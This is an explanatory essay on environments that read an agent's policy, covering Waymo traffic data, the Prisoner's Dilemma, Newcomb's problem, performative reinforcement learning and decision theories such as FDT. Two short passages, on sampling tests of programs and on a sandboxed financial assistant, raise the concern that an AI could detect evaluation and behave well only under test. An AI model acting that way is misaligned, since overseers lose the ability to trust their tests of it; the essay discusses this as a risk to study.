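# Environments that can read an agent's policy, and how this changes optimal behaviour

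## What does it mean for an environment to read a policy?

A policy-dependent environment is one whose outcomes depend on an agent's policy as well as on the actions it actually takes. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Most work in decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards) assumes that outcomes depend on actions alone. This assumption fails when somebody can inspect an agent's program, run a copy of it, or learn from experience how it tends to behave. Philosophers came to the subject through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle involving a predictor, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, and game theorists came to it in the 1980s by studying programs that receive each other's code.

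A simple example is a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical trial in which the car picks at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The car is slower on careful days but has fewer accidents, and the careful style presumably does better overall. Now suppose the careful version goes on sale and spreads. Other drivers read about these cars, or meet a few, and learn that they rarely take risks. Some start cutting in front of them and ignoring their right of way. Trips become much longer, and part of the safety gain disappears. The trial could not have revealed this, because it tested the careful style while other drivers' expectations stayed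 the same.

Something like this seems to happen around Waymo's robotaxis, though the evidence is uneven. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, regardless of who has the right of way, because she knows the Waymo will stop. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them.

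The best road data come from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They compared 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in front of a human-driven car nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the other cars, and most of the difference remained when they compared cars at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), and the data do not show that drivers cut in front of it more often.

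The numbers are consistent with drivers exploiting a cautious policy, but they don't establish it, because there are also more ordinary explanations. A Waymo leaves more room ahead, and Alhuraish and colleagues concede that this alone may encourage drivers to cut in. The cars that cut in front of it were also pulling away faster, by a median of 6.9 km/h compared with 3.8, so they needed less room.

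### Choosing a policy and choosing an action

The environment is everything outside the agent that helps determine what happens. A reward is a number that scores how well things went, and the expected reward is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the usual model, the agent looks for the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees pictures, while the game contains no model of the player. The agent and environment are no longer separate in this way once the environment contains copies of the agent or good predictions of it.

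In the ordinary model, the reward depends on the situation *s* and the action *a*. Bell and colleagues let it depend on the policy π too, as R(*s*, *a*, π), so the same action in the same situation can earn different rewards under different policies. The next situation may also depend on π.

Some invented numbers show what the extra term does. Let *p* be the probability that the car drives carefully on any given day. A careful trip is worth 10 and an aggressive one 7, but other drivers take advantage of the car in proportion to its reputation for care, which costs it *kp* on every trip, whatever its style that day. The two kinds of trip are then worth:

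- careful: 10 − *kp*
- aggressive: 7 − *kp*

On any single day, careful driving is better by 3, but the expected reward of the whole policy is 7 + (3 − *k*)*p*. If *k* is below 3, the car should still always drive carefully. If *k* is 8, a car that is always careful averages 2 and one that is always aggressive averages 7, even though a careful trip would have gone better on each of the aggressive days. A manufacturer who compares careful and aggressive days will measure the difference of 3 but not the effect of *k*.

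Choosing a policy that somebody reads changes how others behave before the agent acts, which choosing an action does not do. Whether this effect is large enough to matter is an empirical question. For most of what a car does, the effect is probably zero, because wet roads and red lights don't respond to how the car is known to drive.

The effect also occurs outside traffic. Many people skip a cat video they would enjoy because they know that if they watch it, the site will show them cat videos for weeks. Bell and colleagues point out that whether one recommendation succeeds depends on what users believe about how the site makes recommendations in general.

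### The Prisoner's Dilemma

When the reader has its own goals, game theory provides useful terms for describing the situation. A normal-form game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Players choose without seeing one another's choices. A pure strategy is a single action chosen with certainty, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In a game played once without a reader, a policy is a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

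The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard test case. Alice and Bob each either cooperate or defect. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. She gets 1 more by defecting whatever Bob does, so defection is her dominant strategy. The same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each of them with 0 when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

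With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other receives 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar reading of the game, as a choice between selfishness and altruism in which both players prefer the altruistic outcome to the selfish one.

The argument for defection assumes that Bob's action stays the same when Alice's changes. Suppose instead that Bob reads Alice's policy and cooperates with the same probability she does. If Alice cooperates with probability *p*, she loses *p* on average and receives 3*p*, for a net gain of 2*p*, so her best policy is to always cooperate. But once Bob has read her policy and chosen his move, she would still gain 1 by defecting. Alice does better with a generous policy because Bob reads it, unlike in the road example, where being read made the considerate policy do worse.

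But if Bob cares only about his payoff and reads that Alice is certain to cooperate, he should defect and take the 3. Alice needs a commitment, meaning a way to fix her future behaviour that others can verify. Her commitment must also be conditional, so that she cooperates only if Bob does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says commitment devices are meant to overcome the incentive to renege on a cooperative arrangement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts program code, neural network weights, company bylaws and national constitutions as such devices. Two programs that make conditional commitments can sustain cooperation in what game theorists call a program equilibrium.

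A promise can be conditional too. The trouble is that Bob can't check a promise, and he may be able to check a program.

### What a reader can have

An environment has the fullest access to a policy when it can read the policy's source code or, for a neural network, its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to allocate. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent on cleaning the other town's streets at 0. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.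 If AI systems run the funds and their code is public, whether because donors insist on it or because outsiders may spot bugs, each system can read the other's code before it allocates the money.

An environment can have a policy's code without being able to predict what the policy will do. Bell and colleagues note that working out exact action probabilities from a program may be infeasible. Even an environment that has the exact probabilities may be unable to predict which action will be sampled, which is what matters.

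*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play against Alice, and randomising protects him only if she can't find out the result in advance. If the robot plays each move with probability one third, learning only those probabilities doesn't help Alice. If she can also predict its source of randomness (in practice, if she has the seed that starts its random number generator), she knows which move it will play and wins every time. Suppose Bob instead owns three robots, one for each move, and picks among them at random. Then even the weaker kind of access is enough to beat him, because the robot he sends always plays the same move.

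Many readers cannot see the code and can only sample the program's behaviour. Anyone who can query a deployed AI model, for example, can estimate how often it gives each answer by asking the same question many times. Sampling can miss rare behaviour. A program that defects 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred independent tests without defecting. The problem is worse if the program can distinguish a test from real use, because it can then behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues connect this worry with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

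Past behaviour is the most familiar source of information about a policy, and the one other drivers rely on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes monitoring and reputation, which show what an agent has done, from code and simulation, which may show what it will do. The difference is smaller for mass-produced agents. Someone who has watched one human driver at a junction knows little about the next, but cars that run the same software share a policy, so an encounter with one is evidence about all of them.

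Finally, a reader may know only how closely the other agent resembles itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the players see a single number that measures how different their policies are. Similarly, two agents might be able to tell that they came from the same code base. An agent with some idea of its own behaviour can then guess at the other's.

Language models respond to claims about how similar another player is to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma was similar to them by a stated percentage, from 0 to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. But in further tests, the Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. A model can therefore act on a claim of similarity without learning anything about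 the other player's policy, and responding to a random score hardly counts as reading that policy.

### Who reads, and who knows about it

In the charity example, the reader is another player with its own interests. The reader can also be an overseer, such as a company that tests a model and decides from the results whether to release it. Or it can be the environment at large, such as the drivers around a Waymo. These drivers have no common plan, and there is no reason to expect a best response from them. Bell and colleagues argue that most people probably don't reason well about small chances of a crash, and that they work from a simplified picture of how the car drives. Their model therefore lets the environment react to a policy in any way, whereas in a game the other players would have to respond rationally.

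Reading may also be one-way or mutual. A person who hires an AI assistant may be able to examine it, while the assistant can't examine the person in a comparable way. The two charity funds examine each other. If each fund's program starts by running the other's to see what it will do, neither program ever finishes.

It also matters whether the agent can tell that someone is reading it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver, Alice, who can pay a programmer $7,000 to run an AI financial assistant in a sandbox before she trusts it with her money. The paper assumes that the assistant either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it. If the assistant could detect the simulation and react to it, Alice would learn only how it behaves in a sandbox, which might differ from how it would handle her money.

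Whoever picks the policy may know that the environment reads it, even if the agent does not. In KRWG's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that early Waymos always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. The company has since made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive" because, a Waymo manager told her, cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. This change did not require the cars to have any information about their reputation. People at Waymo chose the new policy, and other drivers, who had got used to the old one, now have to learn it.

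## Which policy is best when rewards depend on the policy itself?

The usual model of an agent that makes a series of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), the model that Bell and colleagues apply to the self-driving car, the transitions and rewards can also depend on the agent's policy π. The reward for an action can depend on how likely the agent was to take it, or on what the agent would do in some other state.

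The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward after allowing for the reader's response to it. If there is only one state, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a, π)

where r(a, π) is the average reward for action a while π is in place. Suppose there are two actions, and p is the probability of the first. Then V(p) = p r₁(p) + (1 − p) r₂(p). The derivative, which is the rate at which the value changes as p rises, has two parts:

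V′(p) = [r₁(p) − r₂(p)] + [p r₁′(p) + (1 − p) r₂′(p)]

The first bracket, the effect of acting, is what the agent gains by taking the first action more often while the environment's response stays the same. The second bracket, the effect of being read, is the change in the rewards themselves when the policy changes. In an MDP the second bracket is always zero. For the self-driving car, the effect of acting carefully was 3 and the effect of being read was −k.

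*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for environments with many states. Its formula has the usual term for acting, a term for how the policy changes the rewards, and a term for how it changes the transitions. In one example, a bank's approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of later applicants. In the paper's simulation, a lending rule that accounts for this shift earns a different average return from one that treats the applicants as fixed.

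### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues use prizes of 5 and 10 instead. If the agent's policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p too, as if the predictor had drawn its own action from the same policy. The average rewards are:

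- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 5 + 10p

For any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, because it adds the transparent box to whatever the opaque one contains. But the policy also affects what the predictor puts in the opaque box. If an agent one-boxes with probability p, its expected reward is 10p² + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. The best policy is therefore p = 1, which earns 10, while always two-boxing earns 5. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing loses the 5 in the transparent box but adds 10 to the opaque one, because the predictor reads the policy. Philosophers disagree about whether one-boxing is rational once the predictor has filled the box, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

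One-boxing can be the best policy even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses prizes of 1 and 10 and a predictor with accuracy α. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The policy's value then changes with p at a rate of 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best if the accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best below that. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. With the original prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5005.

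An NDP can represent any of these predictors. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), where CDT stands for causal decision theory, uses a more specific model. Certain parts of the environment, called dependants, have their own policies, each of which is a function F of the agent's policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a dependant with F(p) = p. For a less accurate predictor, F is the formula with α above. F specifies how a dependant uses the agent's policy, but it would be hard to write down such a function for a street full of human drivers.

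### Death in Damascus

Acting and being read can also affect the reward in the same direction. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death will come for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it dies if it is in the same city as Death. Death can predict the agent's policy and has already chosen a city.

Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0, and let p now be the probability that the agent stays. Death goes to Damascus with the same probability. Staying earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p, so the value of the policy is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 if the agent always stays or always flees. It reaches its maximum of 5 at p = ½, so the only optimal policy is to choose each option with probability ½.

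Here each bracket of the derivative equals 10 − 20p. If the agent is more likely to stay than to flee, fleeing more often helps in two ways. It sends the agent to the city where Death is less likely to be, and it makes Death less likely to wait in the city the agent usually picks. Both effects are zero at p = ½, where the two cities are equally good.

The best policy can also include an action that is worse than the alternative. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), which studies policy-dependent environments under a different name, gives an example with one state. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Action b is better whenever θ is above zero. The value of the policy is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼. The agent should therefore take the worse action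 a quarter of the time, because this raises the reward for the better one. This policy isn't ratifiable, because it sometimes takes an action that isn't the best one given that the policy is in place.

### Why standard methods can miss the best policy

Many methods for solving MDPs rely on the Bellman optimality equation. It states that the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best action available there, where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Bell and colleagues point out that the equation fails in Newcomb's problem. The best policy earns 10, but under that policy two-boxing would earn 15, so the equation would require 10 to equal 15.

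In Death in Damascus, the equation holds but doesn't help the agent choose a policy. When the agent mixes evenly between its two actions, the policy and both actions are each worth 5. An agent that compared only the actions would have no reason to prefer mixing to always staying, even though always staying earns 0.

An MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. With one state, this is because a policy's value is an average of fixed rewards, which can't exceed the largest of them. In an NDP, the rewards can change with the policy's action probabilities, so a mixture can do better than any single action, and sometimes every optimal policy randomises.

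One remedy is to compare whole policies. Aryal and colleagues give their agent a list of candidate policies and the full rules of Newcomb's problem, from which it computes each policy's expected reward. In larger problems the list would be far too long. The formula that Basu and colleagues derive can guide a gradual search instead, but it requires an estimate of how the environment responds to the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) avoids the need for this estimate by trying pairs of slightly different policies and comparing their total rewards. Chen and Huang prove that their method approaches the optimum if, among other conditions, the environment responds smoothly to the policy and its response is weak relative to a bonus that the agent receives for randomising.

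There may also be no optimal policy. Suppose Newcomb's predictor knows the exact probability p that the agent takes only the opaque box, and fills that box only if p is above ½. An agent above that threshold earns 10 + 5(1 − p) on average, which is 12 at p = 0.6 and 12.45 at p = 0.51. Its average earnings approach 12.5 as p falls toward ½, but at p = ½ the box is empty and it earns only 2.5. Any policy above the threshold can therefore be improved by moving p slightly closer to ½.

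An optimal policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, because the expected reward is then a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of policies and must reach a maximum. Bell and colleagues think this condition often holds in practice, because many environments that read a policy have to estimate its probabilities by sampling. For example, if the predictor draws three actions from the policy and fills the box when at least two of them are one-boxing, the best policy is to one-box about 91% of the time, for an average reward of about 10.2.

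But continuity is not guaranteed when another player reads the policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that players who keep switching to their best response often change their behaviour abruptly.

### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the seed

Randomising helps the agent in Death in Damascus only if Death can't foresee the result, as in rock-paper-scissors. If Death knows only the probabilities, choosing each city with equal probability earns the agent 5 on average. If Death also knows the random seed, it goes to whichever city the agent will choose, and the agent earns 0 whatever the probabilities.

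Giving the predictor the agent's random seed doesn't change a policy's value in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with the seed fills the opaque box exactly when the agent is about to one-box, so the agent earns 10 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The average is 5 + 5p, the same as without the seed. The reward is a sum of two parts, 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 5 if the agent takes both boxes, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. The seed does matter in Death in Damascus, where the reward depends entirely on whether the agent's and Death's choices match.

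The seed does change which action is better in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing now always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5, so the reward depends only on the action and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor likewise foresees the action itself, with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may be able to predict the probabilities.

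The timing of the randomisation also matters. Mandal considers agents that randomly draw a policy to follow at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. An agent that picks "always stay" or "always flee" with equal probability therefore earns 0 in Death in Damascus, although it ends up in each city as often as an agent that mixes evenly. The owner of the three rock-paper-scissors robots had the same problem.

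Running a copy of a program doesn't necessarily reveal its next random choice. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, propose training guards in a video game to ignore certain players. The training environment computes what a guard's policy would do if the player were invisible, and penalises the guard for doing anything else. But if this computation uses up a number from the random number generator, the result may differ from the guard's real action for that reason alone. They suggest giving each policy a separate generator that advances only when the policy is trained.

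### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines a broader class called extended environments. An extended environment receives the agent as an input and can run copies of it on any history, including ones that have not occurred. In the practical version, identically trained copies must act identically within the same run, for instance by using the same list of random numbers, which is equivalent to giving the environment the seed.

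In one example, the Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It earns 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. On the other turns its action has no effect, and the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would have pushed a button had there been one. The agent earns −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't.

If the agent pushes with probability x, its average reward is 0.25(2x − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2x), or 0.5 − x. So it should never push the button, even though pushing is better every time it sees one. If buttons appeared on more than half of turns, it should always push. In an NDP, unlike in an MDP, the best policy can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on the Tempting Button for 100,000 steps. All four averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 per turn, while never pushing would have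 earned 0.5.

The Tempting Button can still be written as an NDP, because the environment only queries what the agent's current policy would do in another state. Another of Alexander and Pedersen's environments goes further and rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. To check this, the environment has to train a copy of the agent on a different history. Alexander and Pedersen explain that an NDP can query the agent's policy as it currently stands, while an extended environment can query how the agent would act after any training.

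Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. They therefore propose average performance as a measure of self-reflection. The ideal version averages over every computable extended environment whose total reward stays between −1 and 1, with more weight on simpler environments. In practice, they used 25 environments, plus a copy of each with the rewards reversed so that agents that ignore their surroundings score 0.

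The results give some reason to doubt that the practical test measures self-reflection. The highest score, 0.757, went to an agent that just takes the first action it has never been punished for in the same situation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their collection.

Alexander and colleagues also tested a modification called a reality check, which makes an agent repeat one fixed action forever if its history contains an action it wouldn't have taken. An agent's real history never contains such an action, so in an ordinary environment the modified agent behaves exactly like the original. Yet the score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, rose from 0.070 to 0.333. They regard the check as a form of self-reflection, but also explain that it makes the agent's behaviour in impossible situations trivial, so environments that depend on that behaviour become easier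 to predict. The higher score may therefore mean only that the agent has become simpler to simulate.

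## Is it rational to follow that policy once the reading is over?

The best policy to adopt in advance can require an act that costs the agent money later. In the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't force the agent to pay, but she is very good at detecting lies. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume that she is right 99% of the time and that being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

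An agent that would pay usually gets the lift and loses $1,000, but 1% of the time the driver misjudges it and the agent loses $1,000,000. Its average loss is $10,990. An agent that wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average, so the ex ante optimal policy is to pay. But once an agent has reached the city, it is safe whether or not it pays, and paying just leaves it $1,000 poorer.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box when it sees that both are full. If she is right 99% of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 earns about $990,000 on average, and one that would take both boxes earns $11,000. Yet an agent looking at two full boxes can see that it would get $1,000 more by taking both.

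Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest the wording may explain this, since a hitchhiker who doesn't pay also betrays someone who saved its life.

### What the decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what the act would cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should judge an act by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had performed the act. In the original Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents, while an evidential agent takes only the opaque box because doing so is good evidence that the box is full.

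Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should refuse to pay the driver in the hitchhiker case and take both boxes when they are transparent. In the hitchhiker case, refusing can't put the agent back in the desert, and paying gives it no new evidence that the driver picked it up, because it already knows it is in the city.

Other theories have the agent choose a whole policy and then stick to it. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is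 high, and she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. This costs her 50 cents a game on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card. Bob needs a good idea of how she thinks for this to work, but no special powers of prediction.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also defends functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. The driver's judgement and the agent's later choice both depend on this function. So when an FDT agent in the city imagines refusing to pay, it also imagines that the driver probably left it in the desert.

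In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) considers comprehensive strategies, which each specify an act for every possible decision problem. In his cohesive decision theory, the agent follows the strategy that had the highest expected utility from its initial point of view. The theory has two versions, one using causal expected utility and the other evidential.

| | Newcomb's problem | Two full transparent boxes | Hitchhiker in the city |
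|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | take both | take both | don't pay |
| **Evidential** | take one | take both | don't pay |
| **Policy-selection** | take one | take one | pay |

The last row has an exception for the causal version of cohesive theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent existed, no strategy the agent adopts can cause her to fill the box, so this version also recommends taking both boxes.

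### Which policy to install

There is much less disagreement about what kind of agent to build. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. But he accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how often others will blackmail it, as well as how it responds when they do. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. The right disposition may then be to pay the driver, even though the right act in the city is to keep the money.

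Causal theorists can therefore endorse the policy in advance, and a causal agent would pay for a way to commit to it before the reading. Once the predictor has made her prediction, the agent has no reason to commit to taking one box.

The best design also depends on the environment. Schwarz notes that if somebody punishes agents for using FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory, cares about others and has some pride. Such an agent refuses blackmail because it prefers exposure to giving in, though it still takes both boxes from Newcomb's predictor.

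### "Why ain't you rich?"

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper put this question to causal theorists, who expect to end up poorer in Newcomb's problem than people who take one box. They answered that a predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Meacham thinks this answer shows that the causal position is consistent but gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

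A better reply is that evidential agents face the same question. They end up poor when the boxes are transparent, and Meacham describes a betting case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which they do worse than causal agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Given either prediction, betting on the Red Sox pays $1 more than betting on the Yankees. An evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series, while a causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to make $7.

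Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents do at least as well as causal and evidential agents in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach the decision. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness is hard to define. If a game punishes anyone who acts as a particular functional agent would, that agent always loses, even though the outcome depends only on actions. MacAskill objects that a claim about an undefined class of problems is weak support for a theory.

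Schwarz objects that success depends on which agents we compare. Agents who see two full boxes and take both leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, but among all agents who meet the predictor, those who would take one are much richer on average. Both sides accept these figures, so citing them can't settle which comparison matters for whether the act is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must be rational to act as though one had committed. A causal theorist can reply that the commitment affects what the predictor does, but the later act doesn't.

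A good plan can conflict with good individual choices even when nobody is reading the agent. In a case Meacham discusses, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the last, and she will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece leaves her better off, so she takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blame such results on the agent's inability to bind itself, not on the decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence and adds that it would help evidential theorists more than causal ones, because an evidential agent that can bind itself gets rich even if the predictor acted before the agent was born.

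### Charging causal agents for their theory

A causal agent in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000, so it misses a larger prize but loses nothing it already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where such an agent loses money on average. A seller offers the agent two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

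The seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer must therefore think that one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of being full. If he treats the contents as fixed, he expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying that box for $1. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. He therefore loses 25 cents on average, whereas he would lose nothing by not buying.

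In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could avoid any loss by refusing both offers. Causal theorists say they change their minds in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has looked at the agent in the meantime. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this can't explain the buyer's change of mind, because the seller doesn't look at him between Monday and Tuesday.

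One defence is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. He would have to be completely unpredictable, however, because a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can adjust the amounts and still profit. A deterministic program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its code. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help such a buyer, because neither buying a box nor declining both is ratifiable.

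Another defence is for the buyer to follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay the 20 cents, but he still buys a box in the version with only one decision. This rule also has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The rule tells it to take one box, because on Thursday it would have wanted to commit to that. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

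A more promising change is to let the buyer consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys neither box, and he can still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but it doesn't show that one should follow the ex ante optimal policy, because evidential agents also decline the seller's boxes and still don't pay the driver.

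### Objections to functional decision theory

MacAskill tests functional decision theory (FDT) on a case involving a bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and finds a note from her saying that she predicted "right". Under FDT, the agent should still take the left box and burn to death.

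Taking the left box is the better policy to choose in advance unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the better outcome. In a comment on MacAskill's article, Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that the left box is better given the odds in that account. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether those odds still matter to an agent that can see the bomb.

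Schwarz makes a similar objection with a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer is a reliable but fallible predictor, and the victim will never be in this position again. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have blackmailed someone who refuses. Schwarz calls this insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But FDT doesn't always recommend refusal. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, so an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets agents like it less than one time in a thousand.

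In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If following FDT meant not having a child, he probably wouldn't exist, so under FDT he should have the child. A commenter replied that agents who follow FDT in such a family are at least more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

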